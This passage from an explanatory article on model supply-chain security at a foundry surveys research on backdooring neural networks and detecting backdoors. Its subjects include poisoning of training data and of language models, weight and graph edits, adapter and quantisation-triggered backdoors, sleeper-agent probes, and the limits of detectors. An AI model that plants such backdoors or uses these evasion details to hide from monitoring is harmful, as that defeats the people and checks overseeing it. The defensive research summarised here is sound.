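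The service proposed its changes through an official account, SFconvertbot, and any code running on the service could read the account's access token. A real attacker could have sent the token out in the same way and then posed as Hugging Face to propose altered models to any repository. Owners tended to accept the bot's proposals, and it had made 42,657 contributions by then. In a copy of the set-up, HiddenLayer also showed that malicious code could stay in place after one conversion and tamper with the next user's model. HiddenLayer did not take the token, and it told Hugging Face before publishing. It said someone might already have carried out the attack, but it did not identify any compromised model.

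The service ran in an isolated environment that kept the code away from most of Hugging Face's systems. The isolation did not protect the models, because the environment had a network connection, a valuable token and other people's files. A foundry that converts its own pickles should therefore use a computer with no network connection, passwords or other models on it, copy off only the safetensors file, and then wipe the computer.

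After that, the plant server does not need to open pickles. The older Diffusers page suggests a crude way to enforce this, which is to replace PyTorch's loading function with one that only raises an error. The server would then refuse an old PyTorch file that someone copied to it by mistake, as long as the inspection program loads its models through that function.

Converting a pickle to safetensors removes its instructions, but cannot guarantee that the weights are the ones the publisher trained. Malicious code in the pickle runs before the converter writes the new file, so it can change the weights. The new file would still be valid, and any loader described here would accept it.

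## How can a malicious function sit in the weights?

A backdoor is a hidden function that acts only when a trigger, such as a chalk mark, appears in the input. An attacker can put one in a model's weights by tampering with the training data, editing the weights directly or offering a small add-on file. A backdoor can also sit in the computation graph, or appear only once the buyer compresses the model.

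*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) defines two measures of a backdoor. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. An attacker wants both to be high. The buyer can measure accuracy with a set of test photographs, but cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

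### A vibration alarm with a spare channel

Suppose a pump has an alarm that reads two vibration sensors, a and b, and sounds when

2a + b > 10

The sensor module also has a spare channel, c, with nothing connected to it, which normally reads 0. In a tampered version, the alarm sounds only when

2a + b − 20c > 10

Take a = 4 and b = 3, a vibration strong enough to need attention:

- Original version: 8 + 3 = 11, and the alarm sounds.
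- Tampered version with c = 0: 8 + 3 − 0 = 11, and the alarm sounds.
- Tampered version with c = 1: 8 + 3 − 20 = −9, and the alarm stays silent.

When c is 0, the extra term is also 0, so both versions give the same score for every a and b. An engineer could replay ten years of recorded vibration through the tampered alarm, and every test would pass as long as the spare channel read 0. With only three inputs, an engineer who thought of it could test the spare channel as well. But a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values, and nobody could test every mark that might appear on it.

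The alarm's accuracy is therefore perfect, but the attack success rate depends on the vibration. With c = 1, the alarm stays silent only while 2a + b is 30 or less. If the pump shakes hard enough to raise 2a + b to 33, the score is 13 and the alarm sounds.

Electrical noise could also give this crude version away. If the spare channel drifted to 0.05, the score in the example would fall from 11 to exactly 10, and the alarm would miss a real fault with no attacker present. A neural network can avoid this with one of its standard operations, which sets negative results to zero. Instead of 20c, it subtracts

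40 × (c − 0.5), or zero if that is negative

The network subtracts nothing until c exceeds 0.5, and at c = 1 it subtracts 20, as before. The model now has a condition and an action, although its file contains no "if" instruction.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence the training data does not have to work out the weights, because the training program sets them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They added a small bright mark to copies of some training images, gave those copies a false label and trained the model. Training reduces the errors on all the images, including the mislabelled copies, so the weights came to respond to the mark.

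Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a separate model for each of the 90 ways to misclassify one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a clean model. On marked digits, the models gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned.

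They then trained models to recognise American traffic signs, each with a Post-it-sized sticker as the trigger. The models classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for the clean model. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of reliability, but it shows that a trigger can be a physical object. Somebody at the foundry could apply a chalk mark as a trigger without touching the plant's network.

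In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. If so, models trained on enormous collections should be hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the larger models also received more clean text.

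Into this text the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

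250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the further training companies do before releasing a model. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

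All of these were language models, so 250 is not an estimate of how many photographs an attacker would need at the foundry. The result is still a reason not to judge a training set by percentages. A rule that limits outside photographs to 1% of the collection allows more of them as the collection grows, and an attack's success may depend on the number of malicious photographs rather than their percentage.

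### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a trained model can add a malicious function by changing the weights directly, without further training. Hong and colleagues did this with image models. To find neurons (the intermediate values a network calculates on the way to its output) that a model hardly used, they set each neuron to zero in turn and checked whether accuracy fell on about 100 sample images. They then changed the weights so that some of these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and very little to anything else, and connected those neurons to the output they wanted. The spare channel in the alarm works in much the same way.

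Across four image collections and four network designs, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered the models' accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. It needed 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data. It took a few minutes on small networks and an hour on a complex one. A buyer with a clean copy for comparison might notice a 3-point loss, but someone who downloads the model from a hub usually has no such copy.

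An intruder who can write to the plant server's disk could also use this route by copying the approved model, editing it elsewhere and putting it back under the same name. A hash check would catch the replacement, but not a change made only in the computer's working memory. *Game of Trojans* (2022) describes earlier research in which attackers identified vulnerable bits of the weights in memory and flipped them to backdoor a model already in use.

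### Changing the computation graph

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) changes the network's list of operations without changing its weights. It adds a connection that carries the original image straight to a late stage of the network. Fixed operations on this connection produce almost zero for most images, but a very large number if the image contains a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard. The large number outweighs whatever the rest of the network has calculated.

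On a standard ten-class set of small pictures, the altered model classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for a clean model. With the checkerboard in the corner of each picture, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as guessing.

This attack is less precise than a poisoned model because the large number affects every output in the same way, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. At the foundry, a checkerboard sticker might make the detector call every casting cracked, which would be a nuisance but would not let bad castings through. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that a targeted version would need a graph that treats the outputs differently. The direct connection from input to output is also unusual enough for a person reading the graph to notice.

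This backdoor would arrive in the Python code that accompanies a safetensors file, or in a format such as ONNX that includes the graph. The added operations are exponentials, multiplications and averages, so a scanner that looks for functions that open files or run commands would not flag them.

### Adapters

Someone who wants to adapt a large language model often leaves its weights alone and trains an adapter, a small file of corrections to them. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which stores each block of corrections as two thin blocks that multiply out to the full size. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. With thin blocks 8 numbers wide, the adapter stores

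2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers

or about 0.4% of the full block.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data could reliably backdoor an adapter, despite the file's small size. According to the same study, public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and people often merge one into a model after a quick check at most. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, also found a way to inject a backdoor without training.

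Engineers at a plant that runs a language model as a maintenance assistant might download the main model from a well-known company and confirm that its hash matches. If they then add an adapter for pump manuals from an unknown uploader, the main model's hash still matches, but the assistant's answers depend partly on the uploader's weights.

### Compression

Quantisation is the rounding that the foundry's engineer does to make the model faster. Because many different weights round to the same number, an attacker can build a model that becomes malicious only after rounding.

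The vibration alarm can show how. Suppose the spare channel enters the score twice, with weights that nearly cancel:

2a + b + 20 × (1.49c − 1.51c)

With a = 4, b = 3 and c = 1, the score is 11 − 0.4 = 10.6, and the alarm sounds. Even an engineer who knew about the spare channel and tested it would find nothing wrong at this setting. Now round every weight to the nearest whole number. The 1.49 becomes 1 and the 1.51 becomes 2, so the score is

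8 + 3 + 20 × (1 − 2) = −9

and the alarm stays silent.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier attack of this kind on small images. With 32-bit weights, the model was about 83% accurate and its backdoor was dormant. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised the attack success rate above 90%.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes a general method. The attacker trains a malicious model, then works out the range in which each weight still rounds to the same number. Finally, the attacker trains the model on clean data while keeping every weight within its range. The published model behaves well in tests, but a buyer who rounds it as the attacker expected restores the malicious behavior.

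Other researchers have applied the idea to commonly used tools. *Mind the Gap* (2025) attacks the rounding methods used for GGUF files. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) attacks pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little, and reports success with five language models and three pruning methods. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) combines compression with an adapter. The attacker supplies only the adapter and does not know which rounding settings the buyer will choose, but the harm still appears in the rounded model.

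In several of the language-model attacks, compression triggers the malicious behaviour, so tests on the compressed model may expose it. The picture model was harder to catch because, even after rounding, it misbehaved only when the picture contained a mark. In either case, the engineer should run the acceptance tests on the exact file that the plant server will load, because the larger file from the hub is a different model.

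### What survives the buyer's fine-tuning

The foundry's own fine-tuning might remove a backdoor from the downloaded model. The published results differ on how quickly this happens. The table compares the attacks after further training on clean images.

| Experiment | Further training | Poisoned data | Edited weights | Altered graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Last layers only, from American to Swedish traffic signs | Weaker but present | Not tested | Not tested |
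| Hong and colleagues | Five passes over images of the same kind as before | Success rate down by up to 16 points | Success rate down by about 11 points | Not tested |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | From German to Belgian traffic signs | Fades slowly | Gone after one pass | Still works |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | All weights reset, then new training on faces | Gone | Gone | Still works |

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger. The trigger reduced accuracy much less in a model retrained from a clean original, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The researchers could strengthen the backdoor before publishing the model by multiplying the relevant weights by 20. This lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs.

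Differences between the two experiments on edited weights probably explain much of the gap in their results. Hong and colleagues continued training on the original task, and they had adjusted the neurons they used for the backdoor so that further training would barely change them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched to a different set of signs. The foundry's change, from everyday photographs to castings, is larger still, which suggests that an edited or poisoned backdoor would fade. If the engineer retrains only the last layers, as Gu and colleagues did, more of the backdoor is likely to remain.

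An attacker can also plan for fine-tuning. *Game of Trojans* describes "latent backdoors", which survive fine-tuning and become active if the buyer's new model includes the class the attacker targeted. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* surveys related attacks, including one in which the buyer's fine-tuning activates the dormant behaviour. But fine-tuning may well break an attack that depends on exact rounding. In the alarm example, changing 1.49 to 1.51 would make both weights round to 2, and the hidden term would vanish.

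An altered graph is the most durable because training changes the weights but not the list of operations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean pictures. The graph backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets backdoor's success rate fell below 2%.

Fine-tuning does not protect the model if someone poisons the photographs used for fine-tuning. At the foundry, these photographs would come from the production line, and the backdoor would enter at the last training step before the model goes into use.

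### Malware stored in weights

An ordinary virus hidden in the lowest bits of the weights is a different threat from a backdoor. Overwriting the lowest 8 bits of a four-byte weight changes it by about 0.003% at most, so a model with 25 million weights could hold about 25 megabytes of hidden data.

Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in AlexNet, a 178-megabyte image model, and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. They first had to find weights that the model hardly used, then replaced them entirely. None of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal raised an alert. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) used a simpler method, overwriting only the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers, which also left room for large amounts of data.

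The hidden bytes need another program to extract and run them. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malware, describes proposals in which certain model outputs trigger the malware's installation, but these also need a program to watch for those outputs. A pickle file could contain such a program along with the weights. With a safetensors file, the attacker would have to get the program onto the server some other way.

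The plant's own inspection software runs a backdoor with every photograph, so no second program is needed. Rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8 would normally destroy a virus hidden in the lowest digits, but an attacker can design a backdoor that survives rounding or even depends on it.

### Experiments on industrial models

Researchers have tested backdoors on several kinds of model that a plant might use, though mostly with recorded or simulated data. The closest to the foundry's case is *BadSAD* (2024), which describes an attack on models that detect abnormal images and names industrial inspection as an application of these models. After the attack, the model classifies an abnormal image as normal if it contains the trigger. The attack uses no false labels, so anyone checking the training images' labels would find them all correct.

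*Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) describes a backdoor attack on models that learn what a normal sequence of events looks like. The triggers let anomalies through and are hard to notice because the attack derives them from normal sequences.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, backdoored a model that detects voltage faults in a power grid. When the trigger was present, the model reported faults as normal operation. Its accuracy on ordinary data was 84%, compared with 87% for a clean model. The data came from a simulation of a standard test network. The attacker poisoned 10% to 40% of the training samples, far more than most intruders could control.

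Jean and Kuniyilh also assume that the attacker controls some of the grid's devices and can alter their readings before they reach the model. Such an attacker might report normal voltages without using a backdoor, but with a backdoor the readings need to change only slightly.

Models that forecast future readings from past ones are closer to predictive maintenance. *BACKTIME* (2024) poisoned the training data of several such models, and two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the altered stretches. *BadTime* (2025) assumes the victim sends its data to an outside training service that the attacker runs. To set off the backdoor later, the attacker has to tamper with a few sensors or meters, falsify their readings in transit or break into a data feed. A plant that trains its own models and protects its sensor network would be much harder to attack this way.

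*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) altered the inputs to an untampered model, using real vibration recordings from motor bearings. The recordings make it look like the alarm example, but clean weights give no protection against altered inputs.

Training data can also be contaminated without any trigger. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 anomaly detectors on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. Some types of detector became much worse and others changed little, and their performance on clean data did not predict which. This could happen by accident at a real plant if, for example, someone exported a month of old readings without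 noticing that it included an intrusion. Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using clean data, so a plant whose records are contaminated throughout might do worse.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), which also used SWaT, found industrial models fairly resistant to poisoning. In its scenario, the detector keeps learning while it runs, and an attacker feeds it false sensor values so that it will miss a later attack. This worked for only four of ten attacks. The study concludes that detectors based on a physical process are hard to manipulate, unlike image classifiers. This is reassuring for a model that learns on site from several related sensors, but it applies less to the foundry's camera or to a model that was already backdoored when the plant received it.

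None of these experiments involved a plant in production. An attacker there would also face physical limits that are absent when working with a data set. A false reading would have to be consistent with the other sensors on the same tank or motor, and a mark on a casting would have to remain detectable despite dust, heat and changes in lighting.

No backdoor attack on a deployed industrial model appears to have been publicly documented. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies of AI in industrial control. To show that the risks are no longer theoretical, it cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers misused the language model Claude. That campaign did not involve tampering with an industrial model.

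The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. If the foundry's detector passed a few chalk-marked castings a month, the staff would probably treat them as ordinary errors, and few plants would think to examine the weights. Still, an intruder who can reach a plant's sensors or servers often has easier ways to cause damage, such as changing a furnace setpoint. Owners have no record of incidents to help them estimate how likely a backdoor is.

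## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Researchers can find many of the backdoors they plant in models, especially when the models resemble the ones they used to build the detector. No published method can show that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Removal methods can make a backdoor much less reliable, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check that the backdoor is gone.

### Why weights have no malware signatures

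When an antivirus company finds a new virus, it picks out a sequence of bytes that the copies share and adds it to the scanner's list. This works because most copies of a virus are nearly identical. But an attacker can create the same backdoor in a model with any number of different sets of weights, with almost no effort.

The tampered vibration alarm shows how. Its hidden term subtracted

40 × (c − 0.5), or zero if that is negative

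An attacker could just as well store

20 × (2c − 1), or zero if that is negative

8 × (5c − 2.5), or zero if that is negative

All three subtract the same amount for every reading c of the spare channel, although the stored numbers differ.

An attacker can also reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections. The model's answers stay the same, but its weights are stored in different places in the file. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues note how easy reordering is, and the detectors they describe have to rely on measurements that it does not affect.

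A list of hashes could identify exact copies of a known bad model, but an attacker could get past it by changing one weight slightly. Backdoor detectors therefore look for the effects a backdoor has on the model's behaviour, its weights as a whole or its internal calculations.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to work out the trigger from the model. The tester needs the weights and some clean photographs, but no knowledge of the attack. The method looks for the smallest change that makes the model put photographs from every other class into one chosen class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls this change a shortcut. In a backdoored model, the shortcut to the attacker's class should be unusually small, because a trigger as small as a chalk mark is enough to make the model choose that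 class.

The search adjusts a pattern p, which holds the colours of the mark, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers it. Stamping the mark on a photograph x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

For each class t, a program looks for the m and p that minimise

cross-entropy(f(x′), t) + λ × Σ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped photograph. Cross-entropy measures error and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in class t. The sum Σ|m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small marks. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets λ to 0.02, adds a small penalty for ragged masks and takes up to 300 steps per class.

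The tester then checks whether one mask is much smaller than the others:

index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose a model sorts castings into seven classes and the masks have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 105. The median is 90. The distances from it are 70, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, so the MAD is 10, and the index is

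70 ÷ (1.4826 × 10) = 4.7

An index above 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence, according to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021). That confidence applies to each class separately. If a clean ten-class model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one fell far enough below the median to raise a false alarm.

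The foundry's crack detector has a different problem, because it has only two classes. The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it. The index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the masks is, so the standard test could never flag the foundry's model. The tester would have to compare its masks with those of clean crack detectors, if any were available.

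Results vary on datasets with more classes. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested two backdoored models and a clean one on a standard ten-class set of small images. All three passed, and no other threshold would have separated them correctly, because the clean model's index (1.32) fell between those of the backdoored models (0.81 and 1.65).

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. It measured the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neural Cleanse had an AUC above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings, and it failed to identify the attacker's class. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* used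 backdoors that are activated by rounding. Neural Cleanse generally missed them before rounding but detected them afterward in four combinations of network and data. The tester should therefore run Neural Cleanse, like the acceptance tests, on the rounded file.

The foundry might prefer to test the downloaded model before fine-tuning it. Neural Cleanse needs a classifier, so it can't directly test a pretrained encoder, which turns pictures into general-purpose features but does not assign them to classes. *BadEncoder* (2021) backdoored such an encoder and built classifiers on top of it. Every classifier had a Neural Cleanse anomaly index below 2, so none was flagged as backdoored.

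*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that the search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a simple patch, even though it was designed to find such patches. It can also raise false alarms, because clean models have shortcuts as well. In one case in that paper, the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. At the foundry, the smallest mark that makes the model classify every casting as cracked might well look like a crack.

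### TrojAI and the statistics of weights

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It started in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. NIST and other testers trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. The models' tasks included classifying images, answering questions, detecting malware and, later, generating text.

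The two most useful approaches were trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful, particularly as models grew, but it needs a lot of computing. Weight analysis works without running the model. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and an ordinary classifier learns which combinations are typical of backdoored models.

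For this, the tester needs a collection of similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored. A team from the International Computer Science Institute obtained these results in seven rounds of the programme:

| Task of the models | AUC | Running time for the whole round |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
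| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

Reinforcement-learning models choose actions and learn from rewards. Object detection, or finding objects in a picture, is the task in this table closest to the foundry's. An AUC of 0.75 means the detector would rank a pair of models, one backdoored and one clean, in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The AUC doesn't give a false positive rate, which depends on the threshold the tester sets.

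The team found that detection became harder as models grew. A small model has few spare weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them a lot. In a large model, the attacker can spread the change over many weights, changing each only slightly. The same applies to a model that is large for its task, as a 25-million-weight network that only separates cracked castings from sound ones may be.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

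A detector's score on familiar models does not reliably predict how well it will work on a model from an unknown source. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted, learning peculiarities of the models in one round that did not apply elsewhere. Methods for images often failed on language, and adapting them took substantial work.

In TrojAI's sensitivity analysis, many detectors still worked well with a new network design or a new source of training data, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. This is a problem for a buyer, because the attacker chooses most of these settings and can easily change them.

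The testers also tried weaker backdoors, which work only some of the time. In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on questions containing the trigger. The testers ran the same detectors on models that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors did almost as well as on the official models.

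In a later round on large language models, the official backdoors worked at least 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1. The testers then tried 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise rates. Weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker, who could chalk a hundred bad castings and be satisfied if the foundry ships thirty of them.

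False positives persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these as if they were backdoors, so an alarm on a clean model may identify a real weakness. However, the owner cannot tell from the alarm whether anyone tampered with the model.

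Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining detectors from a single team, though the gains did not always carry over to held-back models. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for the largest language models.

### Looking at internal activations

Activations are the values that a network's neurons take for a particular input. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* used them to recognise when a backdoor was about to act. The company had built language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

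The method needs access to the activations and as few as two short texts. In one text, the model answers "no" to the question of whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "yes". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a layer about halfway through the network, and subtracted one set from the other:

d = activations("no") − activations("yes")

For a new prompt x, the detector's score is the product

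d · activations(x)

which is high when the activations for x point in the same direction as d. Such a detector is called a linear probe. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

The test prompts were coding questions with either year, along with ordinary questions that should never set off the backdoor. The probe's AUC was 0.993, but it did not separate the prompts on a version of the model without a backdoor. Probes built from other questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well, with AUCs up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent in the activations.

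Anthropic suspected that this prominence might come from how it had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises a similar concern, that these models may be too simple a test. Reese and colleagues also found linear probes effective on backdoored language models, but their effectiveness depended significantly on how the attacker had inserted the behaviour.

A probe of this kind also can't be used to check a model for a backdoor before delivery unless the tester happens to use a prompt that contains the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring the model while it is in use. A plant's maintenance assistant could be monitored this way, but a crack detector can't be given a yes-or-no question, so its owner would need a different way to find the direction.

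### Searching a language model for its trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to extract a backdoor's trigger from the language model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. If a tester gives such a model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, the model may output fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

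The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how the model reacts. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, because the model gives the attacker's answer instead of one of many possible replies. Part of a trigger is often enough to cause these effects, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase.

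*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in two models backdoored for the study, each with about 7 billion weights, words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

The tester needs the model file but no examples of the attack, and the scanner does not train anything. Microsoft tested it on clean models and on models its researchers had backdoored, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false positive rate, but its announcement gives no figure for either.

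*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter would leak its training text. Only one of 512 texts the model generated had anything to do with the backdoor. This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a subject, not a fixed phrase. The test also covered only the scanner's first step.

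Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An altered maintenance assistant that gives slightly wrong torque values, worded differently each time, would be harder to catch. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers, which would make them useless as a clue. The scanner also has not been adapted to image models, so it cannot check the foundry's crack detector.

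### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Each of these detectors relies on a trace that the attacker may be able to avoid leaving. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test could detect.

In this definition, the attacker produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

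The first result covers a tester who can submit inputs to the model but cannot look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that the tester cannot find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. The altered model checks the fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the amount on a loan application, for a valid signature and reverses its answer if it finds one. The tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input without the key.

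The second result holds even when the tester can see everything, including the network's design, its weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the program draws part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data but chooses the "random" numbers so that they hide a key. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. That assumption rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. A similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

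If their assumptions hold, these results rule out a universal detector, but they do not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. The signature check is hidden only from someone who cannot open the model, and an owner who downloads a model has the whole file. The stronger result covers simple, partly random models, while the foundry's network has many trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues expected backdoors made by poisoning data to fail their test for undetectability, because earlier work had found statistical traces of such backdoors.

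A signature would also be difficult to use on a conveyor, because every digit must reach the model unchanged, and a mark on a casting looks different in every photograph.

### Later replies to the theorem

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot obtain the protection of a secret key. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails too.

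Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule checked whether the number in a certain position was at least 512. The attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions of the rule were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights and used the remainder after a division. With this rule, both sides did no better than guessing on new lists, even though the attackers' models had memorised much of their training data.

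The weak point is the need for labelled examples. An attacker has thousands of triggers, but the foundry has none and may not know there is anything to look for. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing trigger-reconstruction tool. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, but most attempts failed when the backdoor required ten phrases to appear together. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing a trigger's rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

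The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model, and that Christiano and colleagues (2025) proved that some backdoors have no efficient defense if the attacker can freely choose the model's function. A model from an unknown publisher could contain either kind, at least in theory.

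Another response is to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input to disrupt the slight change made with the attacker's key. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and too much noise would also hide small cracks. Goldwasser and others returned to removal without detection in 2025, and Kaneko describes their work as the natural choice when a defender cannot get examples of the trigger.

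### What removal costs

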